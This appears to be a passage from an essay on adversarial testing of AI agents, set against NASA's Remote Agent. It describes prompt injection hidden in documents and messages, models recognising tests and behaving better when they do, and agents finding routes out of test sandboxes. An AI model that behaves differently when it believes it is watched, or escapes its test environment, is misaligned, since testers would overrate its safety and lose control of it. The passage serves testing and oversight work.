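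Adversarial tests have to cover the text that an agent reads. The Remote Agent read its asteroid goals from a file, so a different file could change its goals, but only to kinds of goals that engineers had defined in its domain model. A language-model agent may treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. Testers need to hide harmful instructions in documents, e-mails and messages from other agents, and check that the agent doesn't follow them.

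Unlike the Remote Agent, a language-model agent may also recognise a test. Operators simulated each fault by giving the Remote Agent false readings, so it could not distinguish simulated faults from real ones. The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* mentions that the agent's own planner scheduled the scripts that would cause these faults. The planner's model treated the scripts as ordinary activities and did not include their effects. The agent's responses were therefore good evidence of how it would respond to real faults with the same readings.

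Language models are trained on many descriptions of tests, and researchers have seen some models point out that a task looks like a test. An unlikely company name or a password left in an obvious place may be enough for a model to recognise one. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 2% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will then measure a rate of only 0.4%. In 300 tests, they would have a 30% chance of seeing no harmful action, compared with 0.2% if the agent never recognised a test.

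More tests of the same kind would not correct this error. Testers can make the cases more realistic, for instance with copies of real tasks, and can compare the results with how the agent behaves after release. But they can't easily show that the agent didn't recognise a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. Monitoring the agent in use is therefore more important than it was for the Remote Agent.

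Developers also need to test the test environment. On the lower testbeds, the Remote Agent could send a harmful command only to a simulator. Koster advised robot authors to start on local servers because a faulty robot could burden other people's machines. An agent with a command line and a network connection can do more than send too many requests. It may find a route out of the test environment that its developers overlooked. They should look for such routes before they run the agent, preferably with help from people who did not build the environment. They also need a separate program that monitors the network and ends the test if the agent contacts anything outside.
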